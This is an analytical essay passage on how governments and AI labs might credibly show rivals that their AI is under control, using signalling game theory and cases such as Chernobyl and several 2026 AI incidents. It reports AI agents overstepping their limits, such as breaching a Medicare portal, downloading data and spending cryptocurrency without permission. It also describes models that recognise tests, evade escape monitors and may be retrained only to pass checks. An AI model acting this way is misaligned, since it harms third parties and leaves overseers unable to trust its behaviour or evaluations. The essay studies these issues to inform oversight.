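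Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long consider a related choice in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020). A state that reveals a secret military capability can gain influence in peacetime, but the capability will be worth less in war if the adversary finds a way to counter it. A state should therefore be more willing to reveal a capability when the adversary can do little about it, or when the state has other capabilities that would do the same job. A state can also reveal only part of a capability. The US Navy's Maritime Strategy, published in 1986, announced that American forces would hunt Soviet missile submarines in a war, but the Navy kept its methods of finding them secret.

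Green and Long write about weapons, which lose value when an adversary learns to counter them. Methods of controlling AI should be easier to share, because an off switch still works after a rival has copied it. Sharing may even make the sender safer, since an accident in the rival's laboratory could harm both countries. By this reasoning, a state should be fairly willing to publish general methods of control but unwilling to publish the layout of a particular data centre. However, some methods of control also make AI more capable. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer to run and more useful as a weapon.

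### METR's redacted assessment

A November 2026 case shows how much evidence can be withheld for these reasons. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, not whether the company could control its models. A rival government might care about both, since faster AI research could be the start of an intelligence recursion.

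Anthropic gave METR access to internal data, let it publish its main conclusions, and then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Helping competitors in this way is a disclosure cost of the kind Verrecchia described.

The redactions led to a dispute with the British parliament. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked for the full report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White confirmed that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's findings, including that its models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. White also accepted that the redactions made METR's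 work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that reasons for keeping material from the public do not justify keeping it from parliament.

Sharing evidence confidentially makes sense with a friendly overseer, but it is much less useful between rivals, because the rival is the one the secrets are being kept from. Two hostile governments would need a go-between that could read the evidence and report only its conclusions.

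METR played roughly that role here. It had secured the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore knew that the evidence existed and would not mistake Anthropic for a company that had none. But they still had to trust METR's interpretation, and METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A Chinese official who was sure of METR's honesty could still wonder whether Chinese experts would have interpreted the evidence differently.

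Anthropic's earlier report on the subject shows how a true statement can leave out something important. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, which METR read, the company put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97. Milgrom's suspicious buyer would have taken "not yet two" to mean "almost two", but most readers are probably less suspicious.

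The difference could affect judgements about risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

An October review of a different part of the same risk report dealt more closely with control. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an arrangement that let Anthropic veto publication or redact any passage. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. This might mean that a developer gives up less by releasing evidence about misbehaving models than by releasing evidence about research methods, which would be good news for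 a state that wants to show control. But the review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal risk report. Reviewers with access to raw logs and training data would have seen more secrets that their review could reveal, and Anthropic might then have redacted more.

### Why hide a failure?

A state that wants to look in control of its AI also has a reason to hide its failures. Whether it does so depends largely on how likely others are to find out. Suppose, hypothetically, that a rival thinks there is a 25% chance that the state's AI is uncontrolled. If the state admits an accident, the rival's estimate rises to 35%. If the state hides the accident and the rival discovers it, the estimate rises to 60%, because the rival now suspects other hidden accidents. Hiding the accident leads to a lower estimate on average if the chance of discovery is below about 29%.

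The Soviet Union hid an accident of a kind that outsiders find hard to confirm. On 2 April 1979 a military facility in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air, and at least 66 people died. Reports reached the Western press within about a year. When the United States asked about them in March 1980, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and kept to this story through the 1980s. In May 1992 Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had caused the outbreak. Matthew Meselson and colleagues confirmed the airborne release in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994). They found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the facility, and that livestock had died further along the same line.

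Soviet leaders were hiding an illegal weapons programme as well as an accident. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbade the facility's work, so an honest account of the release would have exposed the programme. A government with a secret AI project would have a similar problem, because it could not report that an AI had escaped from a data centre without admitting that the data centre existed.

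The reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986, and radiation spread across borders. On the morning of 28 April, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected it. Swedish diplomats in Moscow asked about the radiation but got no explanation. That evening the Soviet news agency TASS issued a statement of a few sentences. Mikhail Gorbachev did not speak about the accident on television until 14 May.

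Part of this delay came from ignorance. The plant's managers at first told Moscow that the reactor was intact, so for some hours Soviet leaders could have given a false assurance in good faith. But by 27 April they knew enough to evacuate the nearby city of Pripyat, and they still did not warn other countries. They might have waited longer if the wind had not carried the radiation to Sweden.

OpenAI's breach of an Australian government website in June 2026 was much less harmful. Researchers had asked an internal OpenAI agent to study medical spending, and it gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the agent obtained public and non-public files but that there was no evidence it had reached personal information. The case involved a company and a friendly government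 rather than two rival states.

| Case | Event | How outsiders learned of it | First admission by those responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sverdlovsk | 2 April 1979 | Press reports within about a year | May 1992, by Russia |
| Chernobyl | 26 April 1986 | Swedish detectors, 28 April 1986 | 28 April 1986 |
| Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 (US time) | OpenAI's email | 10 September 2026 |

OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about the breach, but for most of that time it apparently did not know about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the company's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. So OpenAI could have been unaware of the breach for up to 55 days, and then took at least 29 days to report it. In July it was like one of Dye's managers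 who has no news to disclose, but by late August it was withholding news. Australian officials could not have told whether OpenAI was unaware of the breach or withholding it, because they had not noticed the breach themselves.

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before sharing its findings, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary ones sooner. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologised for the unauthorised access and for the company's response. OpenAI's explanation for the delay is believable, because early reports can be wrong. But a company hoping to delay bad news could give the same explanation, and so could a government.

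The message was also slow to reach senior officials. OpenAI sent it to a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, and staff there saw it the next day. Information Age reports that the prime minister's office and the country's main cyber security officials took nine days to hear of it. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made it public on 24 September. A nine-day delay could be dangerous between nuclear-armed rivals, which is one argument for a US–China channel for AI incidents.

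Albanese called the situation unacceptable and sought advice on whether to involve the federal police. The affair also strengthened his government's case for AI legislation. Those are reasonable responses to a breach, but other developers will have noticed that OpenAI faced them over an incident that Australia had not detected. Developers have less reason to report failures if honest reports reliably lead to investigations and undetected failures have no consequences. A state would have even more reason to keep quiet, because a rival government might respond with sabotage.

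Rivals are also more likely to learn of some failures than others. An AI that attacks someone else's computers may leave traces there, while one that ignores a shutdown order inside its own laboratory leaves evidence only with its developer. Public incidents are therefore likely to overrepresent failures that reached outsiders. A rival that counted only known cases would underestimate the number of failures, and one that tried to correct for this bias might overestimate it.

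### Are admissions more believable?

Someone who admits a failure is usually easier to believe than someone who boasts of a success. American courts accept some second-hand statements as evidence for this reason, since a reasonable person would not have said something so damaging unless it was true. A state that wants its rival's trust might therefore benefit from publishing its worst incidents. Patell and Guest similarly note that a reputation for restraint makes a state's promises more credible. A reputation for admitting accidents might make its claims of control more credible too.

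OpenAI has published such admissions. Its *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026, set out how the company would track and disclose misbehaviour by its models, and included six reports. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, the company also said that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. A month later, Forlini's (2026) *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* counted 19 published cases. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. In another, a model spent cryptocurrency from a wallet its testers had not given it. That incident took place on 26 June, but OpenAI discovered it only in September.

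These reports are good evidence that the incidents happened. They are weaker evidence of how well the AI is controlled overall, which is mostly what a rival deciding whether to attack wants to know. The nineteen reported cases could be nearly all the incidents or a small fraction of them. The published count also tripled in a month without any sign that control had become worse. Most of the incidents dated from May or June, and OpenAI had been reviewing old records and extending its monitoring. A rival that took the rising count to mean control was getting worse would be alarmed by an increase that came partly from better detection.

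States can also admit failures selectively. In August 1986 a Soviet delegation gave experts in Vienna an unusually frank account of the Chernobyl accident, which put most of the blame on the plant's operators. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the UN's nuclear agency, relied on that account in a report that year. The group's 1992 correction, *The Chernobyl Accident: Updating of INSAG-1*, gave much more weight to the reactor's design. Soviet engineers had seen the dangerous behaviour of the control rods at another plant in 1983, and some of the operators' supposed violations had not broken any rule in force at the time. The Soviet Union had several more reactors of the same design, so blaming the operators protected the claim that those were safe. A government could similarly blame an AI incident on a careless engineer when the real cause was a flaw in all of its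 models.

A state or company can make it harder for itself to report selectively by committing in advance to what it will report. OpenAI's framework publicly commits it to reporting serious cases of unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems. But OpenAI decides which cases qualify, and outsiders would know it had broken this commitment only if they learned of a case it had left out.

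Forced admissions deserve less credit. The TASS statement on Chernobyl revealed little about Soviet candour, because Swedish detectors had already found the radiation. OpenAI's disclosure of the Medicare breach is a less clear case. Australia had not noticed the breach, so the disclosure was in one sense voluntary, but OpenAI found the breach in a review that followed the Hugging Face incident in July, when the world was already watching for other cases. Where a law requires reports, as California's does for critical incidents, a report may show only that the developer obeyed the law.

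An admission may also do little harm to the person who makes it. In his statement about Sverdlovsk, Yeltsin blamed the military of a state that no longer existed. The subject was uncomfortable for him because he had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, but he was not admitting a failure of his own government. Likewise, a developer that says the whole industry is moving too fast is partly criticising its competitors. The statement would be more convincing if the developer also gave something up, for instance by pausing its own training.

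Between rival states, admitting a loss of control can be an excuse. A government whose AI has broken into a rival's military network would rather call it an accident than an attack. A government that had ordered the intrusion would also want to call it an accident, so the admission would not help the rival tell which had happened. Australia had little reason to suspect that OpenAI had meant to raid its Medicare statistics. If a Chinese developer sent the same email to the Pentagon, American officials would have to ask whether the AI had really acted on its own.

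## Can a claim that nobody can check be believed?

A rival can believe a claim it can't check if the sender would gain nothing by lying, or would lose too much by it. Every government that fears an attack gains by saying that its AI is under control, so a rival learns very little from that statement alone. The rival can learn more from actions that would be too damaging for a lying government to take, but these show only what the government believes about its AI, and the government may be wrong.

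### When words are enough

Suppose an AI has escaped from a data centre and is spreading through foreign networks. The government responsible asks a rival to disconnect its power grid from the internet. The rival can't check the story but has good reason to act on it. Both countries would suffer if the AI reached the grid, and a government would rarely want to claim falsely that its AI had escaped.

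According to a lecture on cheap talk from MIT OpenCourseWare, if the speaker and the listener want the same outcome in every situation, there is an equilibrium in which the speaker reveals everything. (In an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour.) If their interests are exactly opposed, talk does no better than "babbling", in which the speaker's words have no connection with the truth and the listener ignores them. The lecture credits Schelling with noticing this contrast in 1960.

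Most pairs of governments fall somewhere between these extremes. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses such cases. In its model, the sender knows a number, such as how dangerous a situation is, and reports only a range that contains it. The listener then takes an action that affects them both.

Suppose, for example, that the danger from a sender's AI is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the rival wants its precautions to match the danger. The sender always wants them ten points lower. It can't credibly give the exact figure, because the rival would expect it to understate the danger, but it can credibly say whether the danger is above or below 70. The rival responds to "below" with precautions of 35 and to "above" with precautions of 85, the middle of each range. A sender whose danger is exactly 70 would like precautions of 60, which is equally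 far from both, so it gains nothing by lying. Every other sender prefers the response to the true statement. If the sender wanted precautions only two points lower, it could credibly distinguish up to five ranges. If it wanted them 25 or more points lower, it couldn't credibly say anything about the danger.

When a rival might attack, it can learn much less from what a sender says. A sender with a dangerous AI might want its rival to take more precautions than a sender with a safe one would, but neither wants to be attacked. If a statement made an attack less likely, both types of sender would make it, so the rival would learn nothing from it.

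James Fearon described the same problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He argued that because war harms both sides, there is nearly always a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Rational states may still fail to reach it, for two main reasons. Each state knows things about its own strength and resolve that its rival doesn't, and has an incentive to misrepresent them. States may also be unable to commit to keeping a bargain.

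Fearon was writing about military strength and the will to fight, but both reasons apply to control of AI. Suppose a rival fears only an accident and the sender's AI really is under control. If both governments knew this, neither would want a strike on the data centre. The rival might still strike, because the sender would claim to be in control whether or not it was. Even a rival that believed the claim might strike, because the sender can't easily commit to never training a model that its engineers can't stop.

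In practice, talk between governments has some value. Patell and Guest think that years of regular diplomacy can provide weak evidence about a state's priorities, and can show whether its earlier assurances were believed. Lying is also risky, since an engineer may defect or a spy may copy the real test results. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk and checkable disclosure as the two ends of a continuum, with statements that are possible but costly to fake in between. In its model, nearly every sender exaggerates and listeners allow for this, but they still can't tell apart some of the senders making the most flattering claims. The same problem may apply to a state's claim that its AI is fully under control, since that is about the most flattering claim it could make about its control.

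### How costs can separate types

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) shows how a cost can make a claim believable. In its model, employers can't see how productive an applicant will be. Suppose a productive worker is worth 2 to an employer and an unproductive one is worth 1. A year of college costs the productive worker 0.5 and the unproductive worker, who finds studying harder, 1. If employers pay 2 to people with a year and a half of college and 1 to everyone else, the productive worker enrols, spending 0.75 to gain 1. The unproductive worker doesn't, because the same gain would cost 1.5. Employers can then use the diploma to tell the two apart, even if college teaches nothing. If employers asked for less than one year, both types would enrol, and if they asked for more than two, neither would.

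Fearon applied similar reasoning to international crises in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). A leader can tie their own hands with a public threat that voters will punish them for abandoning, or can sink costs by mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders do not bluff with either signal. They do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying their hands makes war more likely.

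Reassurance needs a signal with the opposite message. Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) examined how a state that wants to cooperate can persuade a suspicious rival. The state can make a concession that is too risky for an aggressive state to copy but small enough for a peaceful state to survive if the rival takes advantage of it. Kydd's main case was the end of the Cold War, when Soviet concessions, including the large troop cuts Gorbachev announced in December 1988, helped change Western opinion of Soviet aims.

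*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2021) extends Fearon's two types of signal to four. They differ in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether its later behaviour changes the amount. Most of the examples in the table come from Patell and Guest's discussion.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Effect of later behaviour | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | The sender pays only if it breaks its commitment | A public promise to respect other states' sovereignty |
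| Sunk | Now | None | Mobilising troops |
| Installment | Later | None | Maintaining a nuclear base in an ally's territory |
| Reducible | Now | The sender can recover some of the cost | Building bomb shelters, which reduce losses if war comes |

Real acts often combine several kinds. Mobilising troops costs money that a government can't get back, but it also improves the army's chances and so makes fighting more attractive. Building the nuclear base is a sunk cost, and only its upkeep is an installment cost. Bomb shelters show that a state is ready to fight, because it recovers the expense by going to war. A state that wanted to reassure its rival would need a cost it could recover by staying peaceful, such as a deposit held abroad.

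Quek's experiments found that all four kinds improved credibility when the costs were high, and that reducible costs did so even when they were low. But *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?* (2024) reviewed the examples of sunk costs in the mainstream international relations literature and found almost no clear-cut cases. Because states hardly ever send this signal, rivals have little practice interpreting it.

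### Patell and Guest's model of restraint

Patell and Guest adapted Fearon's models to a state that is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Only the state knows whether it is restrained or aggressive. It sends a signal that lowers its own payoff by m. The rival sees the signal and either attacks, which lowers each side's payoff by c, or waits. If the rival waits, the state gains the advantage and chooses whether to use it. An aggressive state would gain V_D by using it, and a restrained state would gain nothing. If the state used it, the rival would lose V_B, which is larger than c, so the rival would rather attack than be dominated.

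Patell and Guest give no numbers, but suppose for illustration that c = 20, V_D = 100 and V_B = 60.

A sunk cost is one the state pays whatever happens later. A restrained state that prevents an attack saves 20, so it will pay up to 20 for a signal that works. An aggressive state saves the same 20 and also gets the chance to gain 100, so it will pay up to 120. It can therefore copy any signal that a restrained state is willing to send. This holds for any numbers, because c is always smaller than c + V_D. Installment costs fail for the same reason. Spence's diploma worked as a signal because studying cost the unproductive worker more. Here the signal costs both states the same, and the aggressive state has more to gain from being believed.

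A state that ties its hands, by contrast, incurs the penalty m only if it breaks its promise and uses its advantage. If m is 60, an aggressive state can make the promise, wait until it is dominant, break the promise and still gain 40. If m is at least V_D, here 100, even an aggressive state gains nothing by breaking the promise, so it holds back. The types pool, so the rival still doesn't know which one it faces, but it has no reason to attack.

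A penalty that large may not exist. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if breaking it benefited the United States. Other countries usually hold a state to its word by threatening to treat it worse in future, but a state that dominated them all would have less to fear from this threat. Reducible costs, such as a deposit that the state forfeits if it uses its advantage, avoid some of these difficulties because they don't depend on anyone's disapproval. But the deposit would also have to be at least V_D, and a sum that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer.

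There is one exception to the pooling result. An aggressive state may fear that its rivals will catch up if it leaves its advantage unused. Suppose it counts this risk as a loss of 30, and the penalty for breaking the promise is 150. The state loses 50 overall if it makes the promise and breaks it, 30 if it makes the promise and keeps it, and only 20 if it refuses to make the promise and its rival attacks. So it refuses, which reveals that it is aggressive. But few governments would choose to be attacked rather than make a promise, so this exception seems unlikely to help much.

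A state's type can also change. An election may bring in a more aggressive government, or the same officials may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. Let q be the probability that a state that is restrained today will be aggressive by the time it has its advantage. The rival expects to lose qV_B if it waits and loses c if it attacks, so it attacks if q is greater than c/V_B, which is one third in the example. A rival that is certain the present government is restrained may therefore still attack because it fears what a later government would do.

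This problem mainly affects signals that work by revealing the state's type, though Patell and Guest present it as a problem for tying hands too. A penalty of at least V_D would still deter a state that had turned aggressive, unless the change also increased what the state stood to gain.

Their results are also less discouraging if the rival is unsure that the advantage will ever arrive. If the rival in the example thought the chance was only even, the limit on q would double to two thirds. Patell and Guest consider such uncertainty realistic, and conclude that restraint may be easier to demonstrate than it is in the simplest version of their model.

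### When the hidden fact is control

Patell and Guest's model is about intentions, and only part of it applies to control. In both cases, an assurance with nothing to back it up isn't credible. A government that can't stop its AI would give the same assurance as one that can, because it also wants to avoid an attack.

Sunk costs could work better as a signal of control than as a signal of restraint. In Patell and Guest's model, they fail to signal restraint because an aggressive state gains more than a restrained one from avoiding an attack. A state with an uncontrolled AI probably gains less from avoiding an attack than a state with a controlled one, because the AI might turn against it. Suppose an AI project is worth 50 to a state that controls it but, because of the risk of accidents, only 10 to a state that doesn't. An attack would destroy the project and cause a further loss of 20. The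 first state would then spend up to 70 to prevent the attack and the second only up to 30, so a rival could tell them apart by a signal costing 50.

This depends on the second state's leaders taking the danger seriously. If they expect to solve the problem before anything terrible happens, or think that losing the race would be just as bad, the project may be worth nearly as much to them as to the first state, and then they will send the signal too.

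Tying hands is harder to apply to claims about control, because a government can decide to keep its promise not to dominate anyone but can't simply decide that its AI will not escape. Even a huge penalty would not make every government's AI safe, although it might make some governments more careful.

But a penalty could separate the types. Suppose a government pledges to pay 100 if its AI ever escapes, and the chance of escape is 5% if the AI is under control and 50% if it is not. The pledge has an expected cost of 5 for the first type and 50 for the second. With the project values above, the second type would pay at most 30 to avoid an attack, so it would refuse to make the pledge. A warranty works the same way, because it costs more to offer on a bad product than on a good one. However, the pledge would be no use against the worst accidents, because there might be nobody left to collect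 the payment.

A state's type can also change faster when the hidden fact is whether it controls its AI. A peaceful government usually becomes aggressive because its leaders change or change their minds, but a government can lose control of its AI just by training a new model that is harder to control. In Patell and Guest's condition, V_B would become the rival's loss from an uncontrolled AI. If that loss were 100 and the loss from attacking were still 20, the rival would attack if it thought the next model had more than a one-in-five chance of being uncontrollable. Even a fully convincing assurance about the current model would not prevent this, so the sender would have to give a new assurance for each model, ideally before training it.

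Control is easier to believe in than restraint in one respect. An aggressive government doesn't want to be made less aggressive, but a government whose AI has a faulty off switch wants to repair it, whether or not rivals hear about the repair. A rival can therefore believe that the government is trying to fix its AI without trusting anything it says. Patell and Guest observe that governments and developers already want models that follow instructions, so spending on this is little evidence of restraint unless a public commitment accompanies it. The same spending is better evidence of control, because it makes control more likely.

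Rivals can rely less on this self-interest when the sender is in a hurry. A government that fears falling behind might postpone a repair that would delay its next model by six months. Even a government that is not in a hurry will make a repair only if it knows one is needed.

### When the sender is sincere but wrong

A government may be mistaken about whether its AI is under control, whereas the students in Spence's model know how hard they find studying, and an aggressive state presumably knows that it is aggressive.

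Anthropic made a smaller mistake of this kind in 2026. On 30 July the company disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. The company found this set in August while gathering material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

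The incidents were also caused by a mistake. The test instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. The difference between three incidents and four would hardly matter to a foreign defence ministry. But if the US government had vouched for the July count, a rival that later learned of the fourth incident might not have believed that the government had made an honest mistake.

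We can calculate how such mistakes affect a rival. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 0.4 probability that a sender's AI is uncontrolled. As in the earlier model, the rival attacks if its estimate is above about 0.32. The sender tests its AI and announces whether it passed. The tests miss 30% of uncontrolled systems and wrongly fail 10% of controlled ones.

Suppose there are 100 senders in this position. Forty have uncontrolled AI, and 12 of these pass the tests. The other 60 have controlled AI, and 54 of these pass. If every sender is honest, 66 announce that they passed. After hearing "passed", the rival estimates the chance that the sender's AI is uncontrolled at 12/66, or 0.18, so it does not attack.

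Now suppose the rival thinks that the sender reports honestly only half the time, and otherwise says "passed" whatever the result. In the honest half of cases, the sender gives 6 false assurances and 27 true ones. In the other half, it always says "passed", which adds 20 false assurances and 30 true ones. The rival's estimate is then 26/83, or 0.31, which is barely low enough to prevent an attack. If the sender is honest less than about 48% of the time, "passed" no longer prevents an attack.

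The result also depends on how good the tests are. The table shows the rival's estimate after it hears "passed", first with the original tests and then with tests that miss 60% of uncontrolled systems.

| How often the sender reports honestly | Estimate if tests miss 30% | Estimate if tests miss 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Three-quarters of the time | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Half the time | 0.31 | 0.36 |
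| A quarter of the time | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.40 |

With the weaker tests, the sender has to be honest about 91% of the time to prevent an attack. If the tests miss more than about 63% of uncontrolled systems, the rival attacks even if it is certain that the sender is telling the truth.

A costly signal can help a rival judge whether the sender is honest, but not whether its tests are good. The 12 senders that wrongly passed believe their AI is under control, so they will send any signal and sign any pledge that a safe sender would. At best, a costly signal moves the rival to the top row of the table, as if the sender were always honest. To lower the estimate below 0.18, the sender would need better tests.

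The example also shows why a sender might lie. An honest report of failure would raise the rival's estimate to 0.82 and lead to an attack. Of the 100 senders, 34 fail, and none of them would want to report it, including the six whose AI is under control.

A sender can also mislead its rival without saying anything false, by rerunning the tests until its AI passes. If the attempts are independent, an uncontrolled system has about a 66% chance of passing at least one of three. A rival that knew the sender was prepared to make up to three attempts and had stopped at the first pass should put the probability that the AI is uncontrolled at 0.30. If the limit were four attempts, the rival should put the probability at 0.34 and would attack. An announcement that the AI passed is therefore of little use unless the rival also knows how many times the sender was prepared to try.

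Repairs help more than announcements in this example. Of the 40 uncontrolled systems, 28 fail the tests. If engineers fix half of those, 26 uncontrolled systems remain among the 100 senders. A rival that expected this would lower its estimate from 0.40 to 0.26 without any announcement, and would not attack. The rival would have to believe that the sender tests its AI and acts on the results, but that may be easier to believe than that the sender reports them honestly. The repairs must also be real, and engineers who just retrain a model until it passes may only teach it to pass the tests.

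Nobody knows how many uncontrolled systems the tests miss. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a December report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the findings, reports that in 96% of the episodes in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

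Models sometimes change their behaviour when they recognise a test, so uncontrolled systems could pass much more often than the tests' designers think. Given the 96% figure, a sceptical rival could dismiss a good result by arguing that the model had recognised the test, and the sender would find it hard to prove otherwise. The figure doesn't show that recognising a test changed how Mythos 5.2 behaved.

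There is evidence that an agent's suspicion that it is being tested may not, by itself, change its behaviour much. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and found that all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its results, but telling it what the evaluation was measuring made a substantial difference. Naming the wrong objective moved the results in the opposite direction from naming the right one.

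This is mildly good news for a sender because it suggests that some tests make AI look less safe than it is. It is less useful to a rival, which would have to decide whether the next test was too harsh or too lenient. The two governments could also disagree in good faith about how accurate the tests are. If the sender's engineers think their tests miss 30% of uncontrolled systems and the rival's engineers think they miss 65%, an honest assurance will not convince the rival, even though neither side suspects the other of lying.

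Using several kinds of test would help if they had different weaknesses. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. In the example, if a system passed two independent tests, each as good as the original, an honest report of this would lower the rival's estimate to 0.07. But if both tests had the same weakness, for instance because the model recognised both as tests, the estimate would stay near 0.18.

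Monitoring can also miss escapes. According to 凤凰网, AISI had models try to break out of simulated test environments while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the least protected environment, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a version without its usual safeguards, and the figure excludes the 64% of episodes in which the model refused to try. Even so, a government that relied on such a monitor might have missed more escapes by the newer model than by older ones, and it would have reported just as sincerely that it had seen none.

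## Which costly acts could show control without an inspection?

A state could show control most convincingly by putting up money that it would lose if its AI visibly failed, because a state with poor controls is more likely to lose it. No state is publicly known to have done this. AI companies have paused training and announced off switches, which are easier to arrange but weaker evidence of control.

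An act must pass four tests to reassure a rival well. The rival must be able to see it without sending inspectors. It must hurt a state with uncontrolled AI more than a state with controlled AI. It must not reveal secrets that would help the rival compete or attack. And the state that made it must not be able to undo it quietly once the rival has relaxed. Burning a billion dollars in public would fail only the second test, because it would cost both kinds of state the same.

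### A deposit lost on failure

A deposit works like the earlier pledge to pay if an AI escapes, except that the state hands over the money in advance. Suppose it leaves the money with a neutral bank for a year and loses it if its AI visibly fails. The chance of such a failure is again 0.05 if the AI is under control and 0.5 if it isn't, and avoiding an attack is worth 20 to either kind of state. A state with controlled AI expects to lose a twentieth of the deposit, so it will deposit up to 400. A state with uncontrolled AI expects to lose half, so it will deposit no more than 40. If the rival asks for a sum between 40 and 400, only a state with controlled AI will agree.

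The rival doesn't have to know exactly how much the sender values avoiding an attack. A deposit of 126, for example, separates the two types whenever that value is between about 6 and 63. Showing control may also take a much smaller deposit than showing restraint. A government gains nothing when its AI escapes, so the deposit only has to make bluffing unprofitable, not outweigh the rewards of dominance.

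The deposit works only if outsiders learn of failures. If they learn of one failure in five, the chance of a visible failure drops to 0.01 for a state with controlled AI and 0.1 for a state without it, and the deposit has to be between 200 and 2,000. A state with uncontrolled AI would probably try harder to hide its failures. If it could hide nine in ten, its chance of a visible failure would be 0.05, the same as for a state with controlled AI that hid nothing, and outsiders could not use a deposit of any size to tell the two apart.

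A deposit also gives the sender a new reason to hide failures. If OpenAI had put up a deposit, it would have lost the money by emailing Australia about the Medicare breach. One remedy is to take less from senders that report their own failures. A sender could lose a quarter of the deposit if it reports a failure itself and all of it if others catch the failure. Counting only the deposit, the sender would then lose less on average by reporting whenever the chance of discovery is above 25%.

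The rival might cheat too, by provoking a failure or faking the evidence of one. Patell and Guest note that the larger an automatic penalty is, the surer a state will want to be that an adversary can't trigger it. The bank could pay any forfeited money to a third party, which would at least remove the rival's financial motive.

A deposit shows how confident the sender is. A state that puts up 100 must think its chance of a visible failure is below 20%, and a state that puts up 400 must think it is no more than 5%. A government that sincerely but wrongly believes its AI is under control will therefore put up the deposit too. Suppose the rival initially puts the probability that the AI is uncontrolled at 0.4, and half of the governments with uncontrolled AI don't know it. After the sender puts up the deposit, the rival's estimate falls to 0.25. If more than 70% of those governments don't know,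 the estimate stays above the earlier model's threshold of about 0.32, and the rival attacks anyway.

The United States is also very unlikely, in Patell and Guest's view, to agree today to give up sovereignty as such deposits require.

### Pauses and delays

Anthropic recently made a sacrifice that rivals could at least read about. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay in training, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The company had put off pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei said that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision.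 He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, think the delay will matter much less. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives their median estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days, though they suspect the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Amodei may still be right that six weeks matters commercially, since a competitor that releases its model first can take customers.

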